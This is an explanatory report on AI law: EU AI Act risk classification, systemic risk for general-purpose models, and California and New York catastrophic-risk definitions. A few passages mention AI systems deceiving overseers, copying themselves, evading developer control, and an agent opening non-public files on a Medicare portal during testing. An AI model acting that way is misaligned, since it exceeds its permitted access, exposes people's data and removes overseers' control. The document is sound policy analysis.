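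In one example, AI adjusts combustion in a household gas appliance to save energy. Although saving energy is not a safety function, the AI is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. Software that plans heating around a family's habits is not a safety component, because its failure would cause only discomfort or higher bills. But a heating failure in January could endanger a frail 90-year-old, and the European Commission concedes in a footnote that a thermostat might qualify, depending on its design and on whether its use by vulnerable people is foreseeable.

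Software that times the closing of lift doors also counts, because a malfunction could injure somebody, even if the provider only wanted to make the lift more efficient. A feature that recommends music in a connected toy does not count.

In these cases, the provider has to do a small risk assessment to find out whether the Act requires a full one. Under the draft, a failure must be more than "a theoretical possibility", but the Commission sets no probability threshold. It also does not specify whether the provider should count the danger per appliance or across all the homes that have one. The Act's formula has the same ambiguity. The draft explains "endangerment" as an increase in hazard, although in Guide 51's terms a faulty component increases the risk. The intended meaning is fairly clear, but an engineer who takes the words literally might look for new sources of harm and overlook an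 existing one that has become more likely to cause harm.

The examples for Annex III depend less on engineering. The list includes programs that assess the creditworthiness of "natural persons", meaning human beings. A program that scores mortgage applicants is high-risk, but one that scores only companies is not. The European Commission also does not count a program as high-risk when it examines the finances of an owner who is personally backing a company's loan, because the company is the main beneficiary.

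The classification rules may matter most for general-purpose assistants. If a provider presents an assistant as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as intended and the assistant as high-risk. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not change this if the advertising suggests otherwise. Two assistants built on the same model could therefore fall into different classes because one company wrote its documents more carefully.

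The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) objects to this rule in *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), arguing that it blurs the line between intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, which the Act defines separately. The criticism is fair, since the Siemens study found people confusing the two. But without such a rule, any company could sell a recruitment tool as a general assistant and leave employers to work out how to use it for hiring.

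These guidelines were still a draft in early December 2026. According to Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance-software company, the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and has promised a final version by the end of the year. Even the final guidelines will not be legally binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

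Legislators amended the Act itself while the consultation was still open. The European Commission proposed *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026. The regulation postponed the duties for listed uses by 16 months and those for regulated products by a year.

More than 110 European businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, as the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) notes. The legislators blamed the delay on the late standards and on slow preparation by national authorities. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late again.

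The law scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo believes that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that the EU has only given itself more time.

The delay matters more than an ordinary postponement because the Act mostly exempts systems sold before the requirements apply. If a provider sells even one copy of a CV-ranking program before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The rule helps companies that need legal certainty, but it also gives them a reason not to redesign a flawed program. For systems that public authorities use, the exemption ends in August 2030.

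The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of "safety component". The legislators thought the old definition was so unclear that it risked classifying more systems as high-risk than the Act's approach justified. A component now performs a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems used solely for convenience, user assistance, efficiency or similar purposes do not qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The change mostly writes the interpretation in the Commission's draft into law, and it does not settle the harder question of how likely and how serious a failure must be.

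The new wording may also contain a gap. The definition covers danger to "persons or property", but the exception for failures in convenience features mentions only "health and safety". Suppose AI speeds up a goods lift, and a failure of the AI could crush the cargo without hurting anyone. The definition appears to include this system, but the rule on efficiency features appears to exclude it.

A separate clause excludes products that need an outside check only because of risks other than danger to people, such as radio interference. This makes the need for an outside check a more accurate proxy for such danger.

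The negotiators disagreed most about which product laws should stay in Annex I, and the dispute delayed a deal that observers had expected in late April, according to Mondaq (2026). They eventually removed machinery from the Act's direct scope. An industrial robot with an AI safety component can still be high-risk, but its requirements will come from the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add matching safety rules to that regulation by August 2028.

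The Commission proposed that providers who use the Article 6(3) exit should no longer have to register their systems, as Mondaq reports. The EU's data protection authorities advised against this in a joint opinion in January 2026. Parliament and the Council kept the duty but reduced the information that providers must enter. In the preamble to the regulation, they call registration "crucial" for market surveillance and public accountability. Without it, authorities and journalists would have no simple way to find out which companies had declared their own recruitment or credit software not high-risk.

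### Different treatment of similar dangers

Like most rules, the list has the advantage that people can apply it with little effort and before anyone gets hurt. The start-up study partly supports this, since its reviewers classified 559 of 628 firms from little more than public descriptions, although no regulator or court has checked their answers.

A list can also reflect differences that no test of the software would reveal. The Commission's draft leaves lawyers' legal software out of the high-risk category for the courts because, as the law firm Cuatrecasas (2026) points out, lawyers do not act on behalf of a judicial authority. A program that helps a judge apply the law is on the list. Both programs may be equally accurate, but a judge's mistake binds the parties, while the other side can contest a lawyer's mistake.

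In other cases, the Act's distinctions have much less to do with danger. The appliedAI Institute for Europe notes that software that predicts when equipment needs maintenance may be low-risk in a factory but high-risk on a wind turbine, because a turbine is part of critical infrastructure. Yet a worker beside a failing press might be in more danger than anyone who depends on one turbine. A shopkeeper who pledges her house for a company loan could lose as much from a bad credit score as a mortgage applicant, but the Act's high-risk rules protect only the mortgage applicant.

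DIHK proposes that high-risk classification depend partly on a system's autonomy, so that tools under meaningful human oversight would generally not be high-risk. This would exempt a lot of harmless office software. But oversight often protects people less than it seems. If a program cuts 1,000 applications to 100 and a recruiter carefully reads those 100, a human makes every hiring decision, but nobody looks at the 900 the program rejected.

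Under the Commission's draft, preparatory software loses the exemption if its output "materially" influences the decision about an individual. This test is closer to what matters, because a nurse can lose an interview over a bad translation of her qualifications just as she can over a biased ranking. It is also harder to apply, and DIHK complains that businesses cannot tell what "material influence" means, especially when software from several companies works together.

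For decisions about people's jobs, loans and benefits, a somewhat arbitrary list is better than classifying each system by its measured risk. Classifying by measured risk would, in theory, treat similar dangers more consistently, but it would require a unit of harm that doesn't exist and would encourage risk hacking over whether the law applied at all.

There is less reason to avoid numbers for safety components. The consequences of their failure already matter under the law, and engineers routinely express the risk of failure as a probability. Standards for industrial control systems set target rates of dangerous failure per hour, and the Commission could refer to similar targets in its final guidelines.

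The Act's "high-risk" label covers both a program that wrongly rejects 1% of qualified women and one that wrongly rejects 20%. Researchers who sorted a dataset by this label would learn where people use AI systems, but not which systems are dangerous.

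## Systemic risk in the EU's rules for general-purpose models

A list of high-risk uses works for software with a stated purpose, such as ranking job applications. It works less well for a model that can draft contracts, write code and answer questions about chemistry, because its maker cannot know what customers will do with it. The AI Act has separate rules for these "general-purpose AI models" and puts the heaviest duties on the makers of models "with systemic risk", a term that legislators took from finance and gave a different meaning.

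### The meaning in finance

In a much-cited definition, Kaufman and Scott describe systemic risk in finance as the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system" rather than in individual parts (quoted in Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, 2026). EU law has defined the term since 2010 as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy.

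Suppose ten banks each have a 1% chance of failing this year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 1 in 100 billion billion. But if all ten hold the same mortgage bonds, and a 1-in-100 crash in the bonds' price would ruin them all, that chance is 1 in 100. An inspector who examined one bank at a time would find a 1% risk in both cases. Supervisors therefore need to know which banks hold the same assets, and also which have lent to each other, because one failure can cause the next. Schwarcz, whom Hacker and colleagues also quote, describes successive losses along a chain of institutions.

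AI can create the same kind of link. For example, the twenty employers all wrongly reject the same woman because they share one CV-ranking program. Hacker and colleagues call this a "monoculture effect", and it is close to what financial regulators worry about.

### Three conditions in one definition

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk, in Article 3(65), starts with the model instead of the system around it. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many users or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from the company that trains a model, through the firms that build products on it, to their customers.

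The third condition most resembles systemic risk in finance, since one flaw in a model can reappear in hundreds of products. The first condition has no counterpart in finance, where a small bank's failure can be systemic if it starts a panic, even if the bank was not among the most sophisticated.

Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, also notes that financial crises arise from dependencies inside the financial system, whereas the Act's systemic risks also include a model's effects on society, such as damage to democracy. Negotiators added the concept late, after ChatGPT's release in 2022 showed that the Commission's 2021 proposal had not anticipated models with so many uses. Carey argues that they used "systemic risk" as a stand-in for their uncertainty about what these models would do.

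Recital 110 of the AI Act's preamble mentions major accidents, disinformation, bias, cyberattacks, weapons, models that copy themselves, and an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting a whole city. Only the last of these is clearly systemic in the financial sense. The list seems to reflect what people feared from general-purpose models in 2023.

The reference to the market probably comes from the Act's legal basis. The EU can legislate only where its treaties allow it to, and they give it no general power to protect people from dangerous technology. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national rules for the sake of the internal market. The first purpose listed in Article 1 of the Act is "to improve the functioning of the internal market".

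Hacker and colleagues suggest this explanation but also show that it is incomplete. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, has the same legal basis but does not limit systemic risk to effects on the market. The treaty therefore did not force the drafters to include the market in the definition.

The Act's requirement of a significant market impact could exclude serious harm. If a model makes it easy to produce sexual images of real people without their consent, the victims suffer greatly, but a lawyer would struggle to show a significant effect on trade. Hacker and colleagues propose reading "market" broadly, as a legally constructed space that includes fundamental rights. They admit that the text is not conclusive, because it treats harm to rights as a cause of the market impact, which someone still has to demonstrate. They also propose deleting the market condition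 when legislators next revise the Act, which would solve the problem more cleanly.

### How a model enters the category

A company first has to know whether its model is general-purpose. The Act defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of tasks, but gives no cut-off. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply a rough one. The Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. The test has exceptions both above and below this threshold. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP.

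Article 51 gives two ways for a general-purpose model to count as one with systemic risk. One is to have "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

The Commission can also classify a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it decides that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities. Annex XIII lists seven criteria for this decision: the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the training data, the training compute, the types of input and output, benchmark results, market reach and the number of end users. The Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access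 to it.

Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The lighter duties that apply to all providers of general-purpose models mostly concern documentation and copyright.

A company whose model passes 10^25 FLOP can try to rebut the presumption, but it bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the European Commission considers its arguments. It can show that the model is not among the most advanced, for instance with benchmark scores. It cannot rely on safeguards, because the Commission considers them part of how the company manages systemic risks that the model still poses.

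Hacker and colleagues read the Act differently, arguing that capability alone should not be enough to establish systemic risk and that a model with near-perfect guardrails might pose none. The Commission's reading is easier to apply and probably safer, since users keep finding ways around safeguards and someone who stole the model could remove them. It also follows the Seoul ministers, who wanted to define thresholds for risk before mitigation.

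### Why the Act counts computation

Developers can estimate a model's training compute before they train it, an advantage over measures that require testing the finished model. A common approximation for language models is six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 300 billion parameters that trains on 6 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 300 billion × 6 trillion, or 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than the threshold. Because developers have to reserve computers in advance, the Commission expects them to make this estimate before training starts. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold, which may be months before anyone can test the model.

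A model's training compute is also hard to dispute. Two engineers with the same records will arrive at similar totals, but they could argue indefinitely about whether a model displays "significant generality". The threshold does very well on precision and practicability, two of the requirements on Schuett's list.

The compute threshold's weakness is that it measures risk indirectly, using compute as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk. The legislators knew that the first proxy was imprecise. Under Recital 111, compute is "one of the relevant approximations" for capability according to the state of the art at the time, and benchmarks should supplement it.

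The link between training computation and ability has since weakened, as developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year, matching a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train in 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10^23 in 2026, far below the threshold. Developers can also use distillation, in which a small model learns some of a large model's skills from its outputs, using a fraction of the computation.

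Reinforcement learning causes a different problem. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks, such as mathematical problems with checkable answers, and receives a reward when it succeeds. The computation should count towards the total, because Recital 111 includes fine-tuning and other methods of improving a model before release. But an operation used for practising problems can improve a model's reasoning much more than one used for reading more text, so two models with equal totals may differ greatly in ability. Many of these models also do better when they work longer on each answer, and that extra computation is not training compute. By February 2025, before the duties began to apply, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) already described efficiency gains, distillation and reinforcement learning as undermining the threshold.

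A broader objection concerns the second link, from capability to risk. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, argue that the same model can screen tenants, write children's stories and draft legal documents, and that each use raises different concerns. These uses share only technical properties such as size and compute. Regulators choose those properties because they are easy to measure, and the resulting rules are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". Wang and colleagues would rather regulate the uses.

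This argument is persuasive for tenant screening, where the landlord's decision does the harm, but less so for a model that could help someone make a nerve agent. Legislators have banned that use, but the ban does not require the developer to check what the model can do before releasing it.

### A threshold that could move either way

The Act lets the Commission change the threshold on its own through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. The law firm Pinsent Masons reads Article 51(3) as requiring the Commission to do so whenever the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art. But the Act's two aims require changes in opposite directions.

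If the systemic-risk threshold is meant to single out the most advanced models, as the European Commission says, it should be raised. When negotiators settled on 10^25 FLOP of training compute in December 2023, the Commission thought the threshold covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Developers now use far more compute for training, so many models exceed the threshold without being close to the frontier.

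If the category is instead for models that can do dangerous things, the threshold should go down, because each year a developer needs less compute to produce the same capability. An ability to help with chemical weapons remains dangerous even when newer models have more of it. Article 51(3) mentions algorithmic improvements as a reason for an update, which suggests this second concern, but Article 3(64) defines the category by the first.

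Most of the pressure has been to raise the threshold. In summer 2025, MLex reported that France and Germany wanted a higher one to ease the burden on their own companies, and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision along with a mechanism for rebuttal. The Commission planned to brief the member states that September. In April 2026 it had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were about to pass the threshold, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The July 2026 amendments delayed the rules for high-risk systems but did not change the threshold, and the European Commission's online text of the amended provision, *Article 51*, still gives 10^25. The threshold in California's law on frontier models is ten times higher.

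### What "specific" means

The threshold determines which companies have duties. The risks they must look for depend on the definition of systemic risk, above all on the word "specific". Hacker and colleagues distinguish three ways to read that word.

On the first reading, a *category* of risk, such as help with cyberattacks, must be specific to the most advanced models. Almost no category would qualify, since older models can also help with cyberattacks, for example, to some extent.

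On the second reading, a risk is specific to the most advanced models if its level is significantly higher for them than for others, since Article 3(2) defines risk by probability and severity. For example, less advanced models may give an attacker some help with a biological weapon, but the risk still counts as specific if the most advanced models give much more. A risk that is equally high for all models does not count, however high it is.

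On the third reading, a risk qualifies if it comes from a capability that the most advanced models have, even if other models have it too. Producing text is such a capability, so nearly every harm that text can cause would qualify.

| What must be "specific" | Help with biological weapons | Discriminatory advice |
|---|---|---|
| The category of risk | Not systemic, because older models can give some help | Not systemic, because older models discriminate too |
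| The level of risk | Systemic if the newest models help significantly more | Systemic only if the newest models create significantly more risk |
| A capability that the newest models have, shared or not | Systemic | Systemic |

Hacker and colleagues would prefer the third reading but conclude that the second is the law. Article 51 ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and compute, which would make little sense if ordinary writing counted as a high-impact capability. Recital 110 also describes systemic risks as increasing with capability. Their argument seems right, but it leads to an odd result for harms that do not grow as models improve.

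Suppose a company trained a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and released it in 2023. The model is cheap, and hundreds of careers apps in the EU still use it. Each year a million women ask these apps what salary to request, and the model suggests 3% less to them than to men with the same CV. If one woman in ten ends up with the lower salary, and the typical salary is €40,000, those 100,000 women each lose €1,200 a year, or €120 million a year in total.

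This harm easily meets most of the definition. It violates the right not to suffer discrimination, it affects the labour market by lowering women's pay, and the flaw behind it has spread along the value chain into hundreds of apps. It also resembles systemic risk in finance, because many separate businesses share one faulty component.

It does not meet the "specific" requirement. If the newest models suggest only 1% less to women, the risk falls as models advance, so on the second reading it is not a systemic risk for any of the models. If the newest models have the same 3% gap but ten times as many women consult them, one could argue that they carry a higher level of risk. Discrimination would then count as a systemic risk for their makers, but still not for the company with the 2023 model.

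Hacker and colleagues conclude that large-scale discrimination counts as a systemic risk under the Act, because people use the most advanced models more widely and trust them more. They describe the evidence on bias itself as mixed. Training with human feedback reduces some explicit bias in larger models, but one study found that implicit bias increased with size in OpenAI's GPT and Meta's Llama models.

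The Commission could still designate the 2023 model because of its reach, which Recital 111 mentions as an alternative to capability. It would have to presume a high market impact if 10,000 businesses had registered to use the model. But the company could then reply that its new duties concern only "systemic risks", which by definition are specific to capabilities that its model lacks. The careers advice also does not seem to be on the list of high-risk uses, which covers tools that employers use to recruit and manage people.

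### Two questions in one definition

Hacker and colleagues trace the problem to a confusion between what a systemic risk is and which companies should have to manage one. They would define the risk by its effects, regardless of how advanced the model is, and separately set the conditions under which companies have duties. Those conditions could include training compute, benchmark scores, release date or company size. A legislator might exempt small firms because compliance is expensive, without implying that their models are harmless.

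They also object to the "moving target" that Article 3(64) creates. A model can lose its place among the most advanced when a competitor releases a better one, even if the first model and its users have not changed. The European Commission accepts this and says that "high-impact capabilities" does not refer to a fixed level. An engineer cannot write a lasting test for this property, because a score that qualifies in March may not qualify in October.

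The separation would make the Act clearer, and companies could still tell in advance whether the rules applied to them. But it would also expand their duties, because makers of the most advanced models would have to assess discrimination and false information even where their models do no worse than older ones. People who want a narrow law would resist that.

Hacker and colleagues propose a replacement that is also very broad. Its criteria are the scale of the harm, whether it damages society beyond the sum of individual injuries, whether it is hard to reverse, and whether complex connections let it spread. They find that discrimination, false statements by chatbots and environmental damage can all meet these criteria. A regulator would need another way to decide which risks to deal with first.

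### The Code of Practice and its four risks

The EU left much of this to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can sign it and rely on it to show that they comply with the Act. During the drafting, one side wanted "systemic risk" to mean mainly extreme dangers to society, while the other wanted harm to fundamental rights to get equal attention.

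The result was a compromise in layers. One part of the Code's first appendix names five broad types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Another repeats the conditions in Article 3(65) and adds features that make a risk more likely to be systemic, such as speed and difficulty of reversal. A third lists four specified risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN)
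- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

Signatories must always assess these four risks. They must also look for others among the five broad types, and discrimination is one of the matters to consider. But each company decides whether such a risk is systemic for its own model. Hacker and colleagues doubt that the companies or the Commission's AI Office, which supervises them, will do much about risks outside the four.

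There are good reasons for choosing these four risks. They fit the second reading of "specific", because more capable models can plausibly give an attacker more help or evade oversight better. Testers can build evaluations for them more easily than for effects on "society as a whole", and have begun to do so. Governments had already named most of them at the Bletchley and Seoul summits. A company can also estimate the cost of testing for four risks, but could hardly budget for assessing every effect on fundamental rights. Discrimination is not among the four, but other EU rules deal with it, including the high-risk rules and data protection law.

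The main argument against the list is that it is narrower than the law it implements. Article 3(65) mentions fundamental rights, and Recital 110 mentions harmful bias and discrimination. Hacker and colleagues call the omission a "significant gap" and point out that such harms may be more likely now and may affect many vulnerable people. The other laws do not fully close the gap, as the careers apps show, and the duties for high-risk uses will not apply until December 2027.

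The definition's third condition, that a risk can spread at scale across the value chain, also fits the four risks less well than it fits discrimination. A biased model spreads its bias through every product built on it. But one person could use a single copy of a model to design a pathogen and cause a catastrophe without the harm spreading through the value chain, unless the spread of the capability itself counts. The Code covers the risks that best match the first condition and leaves out harms like discrimination.

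The list is a reasonable guide to what developers should test before release, because it covers the dangers a developer can find in the model itself. It does less well at defining systemic risk, since a cyberattack by one criminal gang may be severe without endangering any wider system.

The Code also leaves companies considerable discretion over the four risks. Signatories promise to keep systemic risks "acceptable", but each sets and justifies its own criteria for what that means, much as providers would under the draft standard for high-risk systems. Carey objects that this lets private companies decide what a legal term means.

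Signing the code of practice is voluntary, and Meta refused, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported. A company that does not sign has the same duties under the Act and must show compliance in some other way.

The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the other set, which covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients of the second set, so outsiders cannot yet tell how it interprets "specific"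 in a disputed case.

### A list without a definition

The DSA, by contrast, lists four kinds of systemic risk that the largest platforms and search engines must assess, without defining the term: the spread of illegal content; negative effects on fundamental rights; effects on elections, public debate and public security; and effects on gender-based violence, minors, public health and people's wellbeing. These duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users, regardless of how advanced their technology is.

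Hacker and colleagues think the DSA does the better job. It names discrimination directly, and a platform that reaches 45 million people remains covered when a newer one appears. If a very large search engine built the 2023 model into its service, it would have to consider the biased salary advice. The DSA would not cover the careers apps, which are too small, or the model's maker.

Some scholars whom Hacker and colleagues cite argue that an open list of risks invites political pressure and bargaining between regulators and platforms. Others have found it hard to say when a harm stops being local and becomes systemic. Without a definition, platforms must make that judgment with little help from the text.

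The AI Act and the DSA overlap when a platform contains an AI model. Hacker and colleagues use the case of Grok, a chatbot that produced sexual images of people without their consent, which the platform X then showed to its users. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, a platform that manages its risks under the DSA is presumed to have met the AI Act's matching duties, unless significant risks appear that the DSA does not cover. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but it works only if the platform assesses the model and the audience together.

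### Models that a company keeps to itself

Neither law contains much about models that their developers never release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The European Commission limits this exclusion by counting a model's life from the start of its main training run. A company that plans to sell the model therefore has to consider systemic risks from that point and notify the Commission early.

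A company that uses a powerful model only for its own research may be exempt from the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Recital 97 says these duties should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes, provided that the processes are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. If an internal model writes most of the code for a company's public chatbot, lawyers could argue either way about whether that work is essential.

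This is how product law normally works, because a product cannot hurt customers before it is sold. It works poorly for loss of control, because a model can deceive its overseers or copy itself to another computer while still in the laboratory. According to Recital 110, systemic risks can arise at any point in a model's life. The OpenAI agent that opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal in June 2026 did so during an internal evaluation. In September 2026, Stijn Huijts, a lawyer at Geradin Partners, argued that incidents during such testing may fall outside the AI Act, and that the DSA does not help when the model is not part of a regulated platform.

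## Catastrophic risk in California and New York law

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk depends on words such as "significant", which companies have to interpret. California's and New York's laws on the most advanced models instead set numerical thresholds for "catastrophic risk": more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Legislators took two years and several drafts to settle on this wording.

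### Critical harm in SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. An early draft was about models with a "hazardous capability", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. A model had one if people could use it to cause certain disasters that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access" to such a model. This test is close to what evaluators now call uplift, but after an attack, a court would struggle to determine how the attackers would have fared without the model.

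The legislature later replaced this with "critical harm", a harm "caused or materially enabled" by a model. AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, reproduces the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). The harm had to take one of four forms:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carried them out or gave precise instructions
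- the same amount of harm from a model acting with limited human oversight, if a person who did the same would have committed a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity

The bill did not define "mass casualties", so a court would have had to decide whether 12 deaths were enough. The clause on comparable harms left the list of harms open-ended. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm from other software to which the model had made no material contribution.

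This vagueness mattered because the definition triggered heavy duties. A developer could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, and had to be able to shut its models down. The penalty for a first offence could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it selected models by their size and cost. Smaller models, he argued, might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of academics for advice. In June 2025 they recommended that legislators focus on "marginal risk", the danger beyond what society already accepts from older technology such as search engines.

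### How SB 53 changed in the summer of 2025

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, replaced most of the earlier duties with transparency requirements. Two analyses by the same committee, written eight weeks apart, show how the bill's definition of "catastrophic risk" changed. The July analysis, California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), describes a threshold of more than 100 people killed or seriously injured. The harm could come from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" and had to involve a "dangerous capability", which the bill defined separately.

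By September, the threshold was more than 50 people, the harm had to arise from a single incident, and the legislature had moved the dangerous capabilities into the main definition. In its September analysis, the committee described most of the summer's changes as concessions "to address opposition concerns". These concessions included new exemptions for publicly available information, lawful federal government activity and losses in share value.

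The committee's list of concessions omits the cut from 100 people to 50, which is unsurprising because the cut widened the definition. The committee doesn't explain the cut or link any change in the definition to a particular company. Three trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, refused to support the bill unless the legislature amended it further, but their letter mostly concerned who the bill covered, how companies would protect their secrets and how large the penalties were. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supported the bill.

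Folding in the dangerous capabilities narrowed the law's coverage of cyberattacks. The capabilities in the July draft included the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", but the final text counts a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. Criminals might use a model to write malware, direct the attack themselves and shut down a group of hospitals, causing 120 patients to die. The July draft covered this case, but the law as signed probably does not. Yet the committee's argument for the bill mentions that models can write the code for a virus.

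### New York adopts California's wording

New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, passed the legislature in June 2025. The original text also used the term "critical harm", set the threshold at 100 people or $1 billion, and prohibited releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of such harm.

The New York bill's causal test was stricter than California's. If another person inflicted the harm, the developer's activities had to be a "substantial factor" in it, and that person's conduct had to be foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. A lawyer could argue that terrorism is a possible but never a probable consequence of releasing a chatbot. The bill might then not have covered the deliberate misuse it was meant to address.

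Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after the legislature agreed to change it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she wrote that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amending text, published by the New York State Senate (2026), repeals the original article and defines catastrophic risk in almost exactly California's words. It drops the ban on release and the "probable consequence" test.

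| | SB 1047 (2024) | RAISE Act, June 2025 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53 as signed; RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Critical harm | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk |
| People | "Mass casualties", undefined | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | More than 50 killed or seriously injured |
| Damage | At least $500 million | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
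| Model's part in the harm | Causes or materially enables it | Causes or materially enables it; stricter test if another person inflicts it | Materially contributes to it | Materially contributes to it |
| Single event required | No | No | Single incident, scheme or course of conduct | Single incident |
| How the harm arises | Weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; crimes with limited oversight; comparable harms | Weapons; crimes without meaningful human intervention | Weapons; cyberattacks or help with them; serious crimes with limited human intervention; evading control | Weapons; cyberattacks, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful oversight; evading control |
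| Public information excluded | Yes | No | No | Yes |

### Conditions that apply together

The final wording has several conditions, and a risk must meet all of them. In California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the casualties or the damage. The harm must also be one "arising from a single incident involving a frontier model doing any of the following":

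- "providing expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user"

Several summaries lose this structure. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the casualty figure and the three kinds of conduct as four separate alternatives. On that reading, a model that escaped its developer's control for an hour would be a catastrophic risk even if it could not hurt anyone. IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* does much the same with New York's original definition. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) keeps the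 conditions together but introduces the conduct with "such as", which turns a closed list into examples. A safety team that wrote its test plan from one of these summaries would test for a different risk from the one in the statute.

### Four test cases

Suppose a group uses expert help from a frontier model to release a nerve agent in a railway station, killing 30 people and seriously injuring 15. The 45 casualties fall below the threshold, and property damage cannot make up the difference, since even $900 million in damage would fall short of the separate threshold for damage. But the definition concerns the *risk* of passing a threshold. Nobody could have known in advance that the attack would harm 45 people rather than 60, so the model may well have posed a catastrophic risk before the attack. It is less clear whether the developer must report the attack. The law requires reports of "harm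 resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", and lawyers could disagree about whether the risk materialised with only 45 casualties.

In a second case, the same group attacks stations in two cities a month apart, causing 30 casualties each time. Neither incident reaches the threshold, though the total is 60. The July draft would probably have treated the attacks as one scheme, but 60 casualties would still have fallen short of its threshold of more than 100. If the group had attacked two stations in one city ten minutes apart, a court would have to decide whether that was one incident or two, because the law doesn't define "incident".

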